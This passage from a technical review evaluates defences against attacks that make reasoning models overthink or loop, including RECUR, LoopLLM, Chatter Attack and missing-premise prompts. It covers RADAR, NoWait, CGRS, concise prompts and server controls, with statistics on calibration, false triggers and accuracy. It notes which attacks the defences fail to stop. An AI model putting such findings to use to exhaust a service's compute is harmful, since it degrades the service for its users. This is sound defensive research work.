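Huang and colleagues don't compare different values of the certainty threshold $\delta$. Their comparison with fixed probabilities of a ban, on 40 competition problems, gave these full results for a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1:

| Probability of the ban | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Reduction in length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 87.5% | 5,861 | – |
| 0.25 | 81.7% | 3,729 | 36% |
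| 0.5 | 80.0% | 3,266 | 44% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 2,373 | 60% |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 | 42% |

When the ban was applied with a fixed probability, even the lowest probability caused more than half the accuracy loss of a complete ban. The certainty-guided version shortened traces about as much as a fixed probability of 0.5 without losing accuracy, so timing seems to matter more than average strength. However, the experiment produced only 120 answers (three runs of 40 problems), and the guided version got just one more right than the model did with no ban.

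The threshold $\delta$ in CGRS also affects strength, because lowering it makes a ban more likely at the same certainty. When a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is split evenly between two one-token answers, the ban applies 71% of the time if $\delta$ is 0.8, 42% at 0.9 and never at 0.95. An operator who wants the model to keep checking in such cases could therefore try 0.95. A smaller vocabulary makes the ban slightly less likely at the same setting. With 32,000 tokens and $\delta$ at 0.9, an even split triggers it 33% of the time.

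Stricter filtering doesn't always produce shorter responses. Liu and colleagues removed "Wait" from the responses used in reinforcement learning when its probability fell below a threshold. They tried several thresholds and found no linear relationship between the threshold and response length. They attribute this to the unpredictability of the training, so it may not apply to a filter that acts only during generation.

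### Calibrating to a false-trigger rate

An operator can set a trigger threshold from benign traces, without knowing what attacks will look like. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, do this for a detector that stops a model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" become too frequent. The detector is designed for questions that lack information rather than for induced self-doubt, but the calibration works with any score.

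The main complication is that a detector has several chances to make a mistake on each request. RADAR checks a text of 16,384 tokens seven times. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false trigger, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^7 \approx 0.068$$

or about 6.8% per request. Checking every 250 tokens, as Xie and colleagues do, would mean 65 checks and a 48% chance. Real checks on the same trace are not independent, because a benign trace that looks suspicious at 1,024 tokens may well look suspicious at 2,048 too. The true rate for seven checks could be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

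One remedy is a stricter limit for each check. The Šidák correction would allow about 0.14% per check to keep the total at 1% over seven checks. Xie and colleagues use this correction in one of their two methods, but acknowledge that it assumes the checks are independent. They also base the number of checks on the median length of the calibration traces, so traces longer than that get more checks than the correction accounts for.

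Their other method handles the dependence directly:

1. Run the model with the defence off on $n$ ordinary requests, and record the detector's score at every scheduled check.
2. Keep only the highest score from each trace.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest and use number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-trigger rate.

If a new benign request comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $\alpha$. With 200 traces and a target of 1%, $k$ is 199 and the threshold is the second-highest score. With fewer than 99 traces at the same target, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the defence never triggers.

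To calibrate RADAR this way, the operator should score each check by the same rule the live defence uses, with the score equal to the probability of the most likely state if that state is harmful, and zero otherwise. The operator can collect the traces with the defence off because it changes nothing until it first triggers.

The 1% false-trigger rate is an average over possible sets of calibration traces. With 200 traces, about one set in 20 would give a threshold whose actual rate is above 2.3%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes Learn-then-Test, which instead chooses a threshold that keeps the risk, here the false-trigger rate, below a target with a stated level of confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need at least 299 benign traces, with none above the threshold.

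*Conformal Thinking* (2026) studies thresholds for stopping a model's reasoning early. When researchers picked thresholds directly from validation results, the error rate on new questions often exceeded the target. Adding a margin for the uncertainty of a finite sample corrected this.

### Most interventions may fall on ordinary requests

A false-trigger rate that looks low can still be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of them but also triggers on 5% of benign requests. It intervenes on 90 attacks and 495 benign requests, so about 85% of its interventions are on benign requests.

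| False-trigger rate | Benign requests affected | Attacks caught | Share of interventions on benign requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 85% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold. The detector with a 5% false-trigger rate is right about 95% of the time, while one that never triggers is right 99% of the time but catches no attacks. Attacks are also far more common in RADAR's test set than they would be in normal traffic, so the threshold with the highest accuracy on that set may be much too low for real use.

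How many false triggers an operator can accept depends on the intervention. At a false-trigger rate of 5%, there are 5.5 false triggers for every attack caught, so the intervention is worthwhile only if the average benefit of catching an attack is more than 5.5 times the average harm to a benign request. A mild intervention that slightly shortens an answer might meet this condition even at a low threshold, but one that often makes answers wrong needs a much higher threshold.

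### Why thresholds need rechecking

Calibration works only if future benign requests resemble those in the calibration set. Xie and colleagues tested this by calibrating several detectors on GSM8K and applying them to other mathematics questions. The false-trigger rates below are for questions that include all the information needed to answer them. The first three rows are averages over several models.

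| Detector | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of the trace | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| Confidence in a tentative answer | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Frequency of uncertainty phrases | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Probe of hidden activations, Qwen3-14B | 6.0% | 2.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |

Every detector stayed close to what appears to be a 5% target for false triggers on GSM-MC, which contains GSM8K problems. MiP and the MMLU questions produce longer traces, so a length limit calibrated on GSM8K cuts off many normal answers. The probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, did even worse. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its false-trigger rate rose from 3% on GSM-MC to 31% on both MiP and MMLU. Xie and colleagues suspect that activations mix many kinds of information and that the probe relied on some specific to GSM8K.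 MiP has only 52 questions, so its percentages are imprecise, but the increase is too large to be chance.

Counting phrases transferred best, perhaps because their meaning changes less between tasks. RADAR is more like the detectors that transferred badly, since it uses trace length and measurements from inside the model. Its best thresholds also differed between models on the same kinds of requests. An operator should therefore recalibrate it after changing the model, and check the false-trigger rate separately for mathematics, code, writing and any other common use. Changes to the temperature or prompt format could also shift the scores. Doubling the output limit to 32,768 tokens would add an eighth check.

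Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to avoid recalibration altogether. Their method, CES, asks the model for a tentative answer after each paragraph and tracks how long that answer has stayed the same. It combines the evidence for stopping into a running product:

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$, between −1 and 1, is the evidence from paragraph $i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is at most 0.5 and depends only on earlier paragraphs. CES stops the reasoning when the product $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the evidence has no tendency to be positive, the product can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the software checks. For $\alpha = 1\%$ the product has to reach 100, which takes at least 13 paragraphs.

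Lee and colleagues compared CES with *Conformal Thinking*'s method, which they calibrated on one model and one set of competition problems. On other models and datasets, the calibrated thresholds often made the reasoning run longer than necessary. Calibration often failed at strict error targets because 50 validation traces were too few. The method adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 50 traces, this margin is about 17 percentage points at 95% confidence, so no threshold could guarantee a 5% error rate.

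CES avoids this problem, but its guarantee covers only movements in the signal, not the chance of stopping on a wrong answer. A model that gradually settles on a wrong answer produces real evidence of stability, and CES may stop it before it can correct itself. The choice of signal also matters because the model's confidence often levels off near its maximum, after which CES accumulates little further evidence. Lee and colleagues found that a smaller $\alpha$ led to fewer errors, but the actual error rate didn't match $\alpha$ closely. An operator who needs a particular false-trigger rate would still have to measure it on benign requests.

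## Effects on accuracy and length for ordinary questions

A false trigger does little harm if the model still answers correctly, so an operator needs to know how each intervention affects answers to ordinary questions. Researchers usually run a model on standard test questions with and without the defence and compare accuracy and average output length. Many of these tests are small. AMC 2023, a set of US mathematics competition problems, has 40 questions, and each year's AIME, which is harder, has 30. One extra correct answer in a single run raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 0.5 points on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), and 0.2 points on MATH-500.

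### The results behind NoWait's headline

Wang and colleagues report that NoWait, which bans reflection words, shortens traces by up to 27% to 51% without making the models less useful. The 27% matches the result for QvQ-72B-Preview on questions about videos, and the 51% matches the result for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking on the university-level image questions of MMMU-Pro. In the main tests on text, the reductions ranged from 13% to 31% and averaged 22%.

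Accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons on images and video, usually by two or three points. The largest losses were on EMMA-mini, which combines text and images in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. QvQ fell from 32% to 28%. Kimi-VL fell from 34.75% to 27.5%, about a fifth fewer correct answers, while its output shrank by 60%. EMMA-mini is also the closest the NoWait experiments come to a test of code, but the published scores don't separate coding from the other subjects.

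The text results depend heavily on whether the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or through distillation. Each cell in the table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in length. Wang and colleagues ran each test five times with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
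|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | +4.3, −30% | −2.0, −16% | +1.3, −31% | – |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | Reinforcement learning | +6.0, −29% | −0.7, −26% | +3.3, −23% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | −0.8, −13% | +2.0, −16% | −2.2, −14% | −6.1, −15% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | −0.8, −29% | −5.3, −23% | −16.7, −18% | −4.8, −16% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | −3.0, −38% | −4.7, −22% | −14.6, −15% | −5.4, −20% |
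| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | +1.8, −44% | −4.7, −23% | −13.3, −32% | +22.7, −47% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | +0.5, −19% | −8.7, −34% | −11.3, −38% | −11.3, −26% |
| R1-7B | Distilled | −1.0, −10% | −8.0, −7% | −8.7, −40% | −8.2, −4% |

With NoWait, all five distilled models lost accuracy on both years of AIME. Each year has only 30 problems, so a single loss might be chance, but losses in all ten comparisons are a clear pattern. On the easier AMC questions, the same models' accuracy changed by three points or less, so a defender who tested NoWait only on easy questions would miss most of the lost accuracy.

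Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they were trained on, including the reflection words, and can't check their work properly without them. The comparison within the Qwen3 family doesn't establish this, because the distilled models are also the smaller ones. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus is better evidence because it has 14 billion parameters, the same as Qwen3-14B, but was trained partly with reinforcement learning and gained 3.3 points on AIME 2025.

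The undefended scores on AIME 2025 also look odd. Qwen3-14B, 8B and 4B scored 78%, 75% and 70%, all above the 67% of the larger Qwen3-32B. If the smaller models were lucky in their undefended runs, their losses in the table are overstated. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the other two distilled models lost 9 and 11 points.

The trade-off was especially poor for R1-7B, which lost about eight points on both AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, although its traces were only 7% and 4% shorter. Shorter reasoning therefore can't be the main cause of the harm. The ban may have blocked useful corrections or forced the model to replace everyday words with awkward substitutes.

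Qwen3-32B lost six points on science questions even though it was trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe the losses on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, as slight. Their figures are in an appendix, which has no results on this benchmark for QwQ-32B or Phi4-Reasoning-Plus.

### CGRS and the choice of average

Huang and colleagues tested CGRS, their certainty-guided ban, on seven models, running each of four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond) three times. They report that output was 18.5% to 41.9% shorter and accuracy fell by at most three points. Their earlier preprint gave the largest loss as 2% and put the results for Qwen3-32B, the model that lost three points, in an appendix.

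These averages weight each benchmark equally, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as MATH-500's 500. The third column below shows the change with every question weighted equally.

| Model | Accuracy change, equal weight per benchmark | Accuracy change, equal weight per question | Reduction in length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | −2.0 | −0.9 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.6 | +0.8 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.7 | +0.6 | 25.4% |
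| Qwen3-32B | −3.0 | −2.6 | 31.2% |
| R1-7B | −1.6 | −3.2 | 41.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | +3.0 | 0.0 | 18.5% |
| QwQ-32B | +0.6 | +0.3 | 30.5% |

R1-Llama-8B's gain disappears because it came almost entirely from AIME, where the model gave nine more correct answers out of 90. R1-7B's loss doubles. Its accuracy was unchanged on AIME and slightly higher on AMC, but fell from 91.3% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 36.2% to 32.8% on GPQA-Diamond. Huang and colleagues also used R1-7B to compare CGRS with fixed bans, but only on AMC, where CGRS appeared harmless.

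Under CGRS, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell most on GPQA-Diamond, from 71.4% to 64.0%, or 44 fewer correct answers out of 594. NoWait lowered the same model's accuracy on the same questions from 69.2% to 63.1%. Two research groups found similar losses with different rules for banning reflection words, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither group explains why this model needs reflection words more for science than for mathematics. The other large model in the CGRS tests, QwQ-32B, gained 0.6 points on GPQA-Diamond.

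Under CGRS, distilled models didn't do consistently worse than the two trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and R1-7B kept or slightly improved their accuracy with 24% to 29% less output. This suggests that banning some reflection words need not make distilled models less accurate if the ban applies mainly when their confidence is already high.

Comparisons between the two papers need care, however, because the same model performed differently in each even without a defence. R1-7B scored 34.7% on AIME 2024 and 49.1% on GPQA-Diamond in the NoWait experiments, but 52.2% and 36.2% in the CGRS experiments. Wang and colleagues ran the model without its chat template, the standard formatting that separates the user's text from the model's, which may explain part of the difference. Both groups also tested a complete ban with this model on AMC. NoWait shortened its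 output by 10% and lowered its accuracy by one point, whereas Huang and colleagues' ban shortened its output by 60% and lowered its accuracy by 11 points. NoWait's list includes all four of the main words on the CGRS list, so a longer CGRS list can't explain NoWait's smaller effect.

Huang and colleagues also compared CGRS with methods that stop the reasoning early. DynaSoR, which stops once several tentative answers match, lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 66.4% to 41.9%, while with CGRS it was 67.0%. GPQA-Diamond offers only four options per question, so tentative answers can easily match before the model has worked anything out.

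Two errors in the comparison make its rankings less reliable. On R1-Llama-8B, the published average for DEER, another early-stopping method, is 56.4% accuracy with 35.7% shorter output. The four benchmark results average 61.8% and 18.4%, so DEER kept the undefended model's accuracy and shortened output as much as CGRS did. TALE, a prompt that sets a token budget, has the same eight accuracies and lengths for Qwen3-4B as for R1-7B, so at least one set must be a copying mistake.

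### A prompt that asks for fewer tokens

Peng and colleagues tried to reduce self-doubt with a prompt, which developers can use without access to the model's internals. The prompt tells the model to check that it has all the necessary information before reasoning deeply, and to say first if anything is missing or ambiguous. Otherwise, the model should answer "with the minimum number of tokens required". Peng and colleagues tested four models at a temperature of 0, so random sampling played no part. Each cell gives the value without the prompt, then with it.

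| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K-Zero accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Mean length over the three sets, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Qwen-14B | 92.4% → 92.4% | 80.6% → 86.2% | 92.8% → 92.2% | 1,585 → 913 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 94.2% → 95.2% | 72.9% → 89.6% | 92.4% → 93.6% | 1,407 → 1,066 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 94.2% → 95.1% | 74.8% → 89.5% | 92.4% → 91.6% | 1,335 → 933 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% → 94.6% | 91.0% → 92.0% | 97.2% → 96.8% | 2,502 → 1,385 |

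Peng and colleagues report a 37.1% reduction in length and a 3.6% gain in accuracy. The accuracy gain is relative, equal to 3.2 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from GSM8K-Zero, where accuracy rose by 9.5 points on average. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average change was less than 0.2 points either way.

They attribute the gains to correcting errors caused by overthinking. This could be right, but GSM8K-Zero is unusual because its questions need almost no calculation. A model that expects a normal word problem may calculate something the question doesn't ask for, and a prompt to check the available information would help prevent that. Either way, a gain on these questions is weak evidence that the prompt would improve ordinary answers.

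The prompt also asks for both an early check and few tokens, and the experiment doesn't test these instructions separately. The request for few tokens could explain much of the reduction in length without any change in self-doubt. On GSM8K, the judge model detected more self-doubt with the prompt. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the share of traces with self-doubt rose from 5.9% to 17.2%, while average length rose slightly, from 551 to 562 tokens. Peng and colleagues suspect that the increase in self-doubt reflects the early check the prompt requests, combined with the short traces. On MATH-500, the share of traces with self-doubt fell from 62% to 38.2%, and length fell by 30%.

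The prompt helped most on questions with missing premises. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, the same model identified the gap in 79.6% of cases, up from 38.1%, and its responses shrank from 1,249 to 446 tokens. Qwen3-32B improved from 36% to 98% on incomplete formulas, with responses an eighth as long. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 remained stable, which suggests that the prompt rarely made models claim that complete questions lacked information, at least in mathematics.

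### RADAR, steering and a ban on repetition

Zhang and colleagues measured what RADAR and its Attention Realignment do to ordinary questions from five sources: GSM8K, GPQA and three subjects from MMLU. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 0.8%, and the published average lengths also fit five equal groups, so each model probably answered 125 questions, 25 from each source. On that assumption, the results are:

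| Model | Correct without RADAR | Correct with RADAR | Change in points | Mean length without RADAR, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Llama-8B | 83 (66.4%) | 82 (65.6%) | −0.8 | 1,357 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 91 (72.8%) | 93 (74.4%) | +1.6 | 1,184 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 (71.2%) | 95 (76.0%) | +4.8 | 1,661 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 82 (65.6%) | 87 (69.6%) | +4.0 | 1,590 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77 (61.6%) | 90 (72.0%) | +10.4 | 2,120 |

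Zhang and colleagues conclude that RADAR largely preserves performance on ordinary questions. They list output length as one of their measures for evaluating it, but report lengths for ordinary questions only when RADAR is not applied, so its effect on the length of those answers is unknown. They note in a caption that the accuracy figures exclude SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but don't explain why.

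The questions also take fairly few tokens for a reasoning model to answer. Even the ones chosen to require reflection took at most 2,702 tokens on average, whereas the undefended Qwen3 models needed 12,700 to 18,100 tokens on AIME. RADAR uses length as one of its inputs, so false triggers seem most likely on long but healthy traces, and this test contains few of them.

The researchers compared RADAR with two alternatives on R1-Llama-8B. AUSteer, which steers a few selected activations, left accuracy unchanged at 66.4%. It could still have changed individual answers, for example by correcting six and spoiling six others.

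The other alternative bans any three-token sequence already in the output. It lowered accuracy to 58.4%, or ten fewer correct answers. Models need to repeat such sequences in ordinary reasoning. If each symbol is a token, a model that has derived "x = 5" can't write it again in its conclusion, and it can use common phrases such as "the number of" only once.

### How large a loss 125 questions could miss

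With 125 questions, R1-Llama-8B's loss of 0.8 points under RADAR is a single answer. That sounds harmless, but the true loss over all similar questions could be much larger. If the defended and undefended results came from separate samples of questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34}{125}} \approx 0.117$$

or about 12 points. The result would be compatible with anything from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 11.

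Both versions answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison can do better. It ignores questions on which the two versions were both right or both wrong. Let $b$ be the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and $c$ the number that changed from wrong to right, out of $n$ questions. The change in accuracy is $d = (c-b)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

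If RADAR made seven of R1-Llama-8B's correct answers wrong and six of its wrong answers right, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 4.9, which is half as wide as the unpaired interval but still far too wide to show that RADAR does not lower accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, which makes even the damage from the repetition ban hard to judge. The published fall of eight points is a net loss of ten correct answers, which could have come about in different ways. If the ban changed only ten answers, all for the worse, the probability of an imbalance at least this large arising by chance would be 0.2%. If it spoiled 15 answers and corrected five, the probability would be 4%. If it spoiled 20 and corrected ten, it would be 10%. Publishing the result for each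 question would show how many answers changed, and would take almost no work.

### A test of harmlessness

Most significance tests check whether a difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant loss" may only mean that there were too few questions. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss is small. The researchers first choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, and the defence passes only if the data rule out a loss that large.

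With a margin of two points and a one-sided 5% test, the defence passes if $d - 1.645\,\text{SE}$ is above −2 points. The number of questions needed also depends on the share of answers that change in either direction, $q$, and on the power, which is the chance that a truly harmless defence passes. For a power of 80%, a margin $m$ and no true loss:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, q}{m^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}550$$

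This calculation assumes that 10% of answers change. With 1,550 questions the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the defence passes if it loses at most ten more answers than it gains. Other assumptions give these numbers:

| Share of answers that change | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 250 |
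| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 500 |

If 10% of answers change, a defence that lowers accuracy by one percentage point would need about 6,200 questions to have an 80% chance of passing a test that allows a loss of up to two points. With 125 questions, the test can reliably rule out only losses of about seven points or more.

Some answers would change even without a defence, because most of these experiments use random sampling. Running the undefended model twice would show how many. Repeated runs of the same question reduce this noise, but 30 problems with five runs each are not equivalent to 150 different problems. The analysis should average the runs for each question before comparing questions. It should also treat mathematics, science and code separately, since an overall average would have hidden Qwen3-32B's loss on GPQA-Diamond.

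If a defence uses a detector, an operator can bound its accuracy loss by counting false triggers, which takes less work than measuring the loss directly. If the defence never triggers on a request, it leaves the answer's probabilities unchanged, so its average loss can't exceed its false-trigger rate. An operator who sees no triggers in 149 randomly chosen benign requests can be 95% confident that the rate, and therefore the loss, is below two percentage points. This method doesn't work for NoWait, which acts on every request, and it gives a loose bound for a detector that triggers often but usually does no harm.

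### Gains without an explanation

Qwen3.6-27B's gain of 10.4 points under RADAR needs as much investigation as a loss would. Zhang and colleagues designed Attention Realignment to leave normal reasoning largely unchanged, so they had no reason to predict 13 more correct answers out of 125. The gain may be due to chance, since the unpaired 95% interval runs from a loss of one point to a gain of 22, and this is the largest of five results. If not, something differed between the two runs, and the same difference could have hidden a real loss on R1-Llama-8B.

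The output limit is one possible cause, because a model that reaches it without answering usually gets the question wrong. A defence that shortens the trace can therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. This may explain some of NoWait's gains on AMC, where Wang and colleagues counted every unfinished trace as an error. It is very unlikely to explain the whole gain on Qwen3.6-27B. If 13 of that model's 125 undefended responses had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the other 112 would have averaged only 464 tokens to give the published mean of 2,120. But the model averaged 1,246 tokens even on the two sets of easier questions.

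The intervention may also have acted too rarely to explain the 13 additional correct answers. In the classification test, RADAR mislabelled at most eight of this model's 125 ordinary traces, and some of those errors were probably confusions between the two harmless states. Even if all eight had triggered the defence, they could account for at most eight of the additional correct answers. More traces may have triggered the defence early and looked normal by their last check, but how often ordinary traces triggered it isn't public.

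Scoring is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues used what they call loose answer scoring but did not define it. If it gives credit whenever the correct answer appears anywhere in the response, a longer response that mentions several options is more likely to be marked correct. The missing length figures would help check this.

NoWait has an even larger unexplained gain, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 53.5% to 76.3% while its output shrank by almost half. That is about 45 more correct answers out of 198 and puts the smallest Qwen3 model seven points above the undefended Qwen3-32B. Three of the other four distilled models lost at least five points on the same questions, and Qwen3-14B lost 4.8. The model may have given more answers in the format the scoring program expected, or the figure may be a misprint.

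A sham intervention would help to find the cause of such gains in accuracy. Researchers would run the complete defence, including its detector and modified software, but multiply every attention weight by 1 or subtract 0 from every logit. If accuracy still rose, the cause would be the software, the prompt or the scoring. If it rose only with the real intervention, researchers could read the answers that changed from wrong to right to see whether the reasoning had improved or the model had merely finished in time.

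## How well the defences stop attacks

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested RADAR, with Attention Realignment switched on, against RECUR, LoopLLM and questions with missing premises. Other researchers tested concise prompts, output limits and server controls against Chatter Attack and the Deadlock Attack.

### RADAR's effect on loops

Zhang and colleagues report that RADAR lowered the average loop rate, the share of generations that end in persistent looping, from 37.0% to 27.2% across five models. (Their conclusion gives the starting average as 36.8%, but the five results average 37.0%.) The rate fell by 16 percentage points on both R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-14B, 10.4 on GLM-4.7-Flash, 4 on QwQ-32B and 2.4 on Qwen3.6-27B. Every rate is a multiple of 0.8%, which suggests 125 attack prompts per model. If so, the fall on Qwen3.6-27B equals three prompts.

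The results also differ greatly between attacks. Each cell below gives the loop rate without RADAR, then with it, apparently for 25 prompts.

| Attack | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RECUR | 56% → 44% | 12% → 8% | 8% → 4% | 4% → 4% | 0% → 0% | 16.0% → 12.0% |
| LoopLLM | 56% → 28% | 36% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 36% | 34.4% → 12.8% |
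| Missing premises | 56% → 48% | 64% → 56% | 80% → 68% | 60% → 48% | 44% → 44% | 60.8% → 52.8% |

On these figures, RADAR prevented 42 of 139 loops, and 27 of those 42 came from LoopLLM. The best result is on R1-Qwen-14B, where LoopLLM loops fell from nine to zero. With only 25 prompts, though, the true loop rate could be as high as 11%.

RADAR corrected missing-premise attacks poorly, even though it had detected them early in the classification test. There it recognised every successful attack of this kind, and its combined probability of a harmful state reached 50% about 4,000 tokens before repetition began. The probability took longer to reach 50% on LoopLLM, where the correction worked much better. This is probably because LoopLLM's loops can repeat text from the prompt, which Attention Realignment can suppress. Changing how the model distributes its attention doesn't supply the information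 that a question with a missing premise lacks. The missing-premise attack was also the only one of the three that Zhang and colleagues didn't use to train the classifier.

The overall results and the results by attack come from different sets of prompts. Without RADAR, QwQ-32B's overall loop rate is 22.4%, but its three rates in the table average 29.3%. The table leaves out a fourth attack, which builds its prompts from text that already causes repetition, and this may account for the difference. In the classification test, every RECUR attack on R1-Llama-8B succeeded, compared with 56% here. One known difference between the tests is the temperature. The researchers used 0.5 to collect traces for the classifier and 0 for attacks in the defence test, which removes the random choices that could break a loop.

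### Three defences on one model

Zhang and colleagues compared RADAR with AUSteer and with a ban on repeated three-token sequences, using only R1-Llama-8B:

| Attack | No defence | RADAR | AUSteer | Ban on repeated sequences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RECUR | 56% | 44% | 48% | 0% |
| LoopLLM | 56% | 28% | 20% | 0% |
| Missing premises | 56% | 48% | 44% | 0% |
| Average | 56.0% | 40.0% | 37.3% | 0.0% |

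If each attack had 25 prompts, AUSteer left 28 loops across the three attacks and RADAR left 30, a difference too small to show which is better. Without a defence, the loop rate is exactly 56% for all three attacks. This could be a coincidence, or the researchers may have chosen the prompts to produce it.

The ban's 0% is almost inevitable, because a model that can't repeat any three tokens in a row can't repeat a passage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ban stops more loops than RADAR, but defend RADAR as a more conservative correction that depends on a diagnosis. The ban lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by eight points. AUSteer didn't lower it at all, though it also acts without a diagnosis.

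### Fewer loops need not mean less text

A defence may stop a model from repeating itself without making its responses much shorter. Suppose ten attacked responses each loop until they reach a limit of 16,000 tokens, and a defence turns five of them into rambling checks that end after 15,000. The loop rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the amount of text falls by only 3%. The ban on repeated sequences could have this effect, since it forces the model to use new wording without making it end the response.

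It is also unclear what counts as a loop. The labelling rules require a response to repeat text and reach the limit, but the same appendix marks all successful attacks as loops, including RECUR attacks whose wording keeps changing. The published loop rate may therefore be the share of responses that reached the limit for any reason. If so, the ban's 0% means that every response ended on its own, which would be a stronger result. Under either definition, the rate excludes pointless checking that stops before the limit, such as the 2,583-token response about chocolate bars and candied apples.

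Zhang and colleagues don't report output lengths with any of the defences on, but the loop rates imply a minimum average length. If 27.2% of attacked responses still reach 16,384 tokens, those responses alone contribute an average of about 4,450 tokens per attack prompt. Ordinary responses averaged about 1,580 tokens across the five models. An attack prompt therefore still produces, on average, at least 2.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary question, even if every response that didn't loop were empty.

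### Concise prompts and PD3F against Chatter Attack

Miao and colleagues report output lengths for Chatter Attack on R1-7B with three defences. Chain of Draft (CoD) prompts the model to reason in brief notes, and CCoT prompts it to be concise. PD3F (2025), developed by several of the researchers who later created RADAR, monitors and controls how much the model writes. Each table cell gives mean output tokens, then accuracy.

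| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MathQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 424, 99.4% | 1,271, 92.5% | 411, 52.3% |
| Attack, no defence | 13,346, 70.4% | 9,578, 16.4% | 7,429, 27.3% |
| Attack, CCoT | 7,809, 25.3% | 8,281, 6.8% | 3,913, 15.2% |
| Attack, CoD | 5,088, 34.6% | 4,819, 7.3% | 3,331, 24.5% |
| Attack, PD3F | 6,698, 55.9% | 5,092, 14.9% | 4,529, 22.4% |

CoD gave the shortest output on all three datasets, but its 5,088 tokens on GSM8K were still 12 times the normal length. The margins of error for CoD and PD3F overlap on every dataset, so it is uncertain which of the two shortens output more.

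All three defences shortened the attacked model's responses but made it less accurate. Miao and colleagues attribute most of the attack's damage to responses that reach the length limit, but this explains even less of the damage when a defence is on. With CoD on GSM8K, at most 31% of responses could have reached the limit, yet 65% were wrong. The concise prompts may themselves reduce accuracy. Against an older attack that barely lengthened most answers, CCoT lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 96.7% to 88.5%. The researchers didn't test the defences without an attack, which would have measured this effect directly.

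These experiments don't cover NoWait, CGRS or Attention Realignment, despite their obvious relevance to an attack built on self-doubt.

### Server controls

Miao and colleagues also tested controls that do not change the model's computation. Their simulated service received a request about every three seconds for 50 minutes. The attacker sent one in ten of these requests, using 20 accounts and five IP addresses.

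| Control | Requests running | Cache memory used | Wait for first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no control | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
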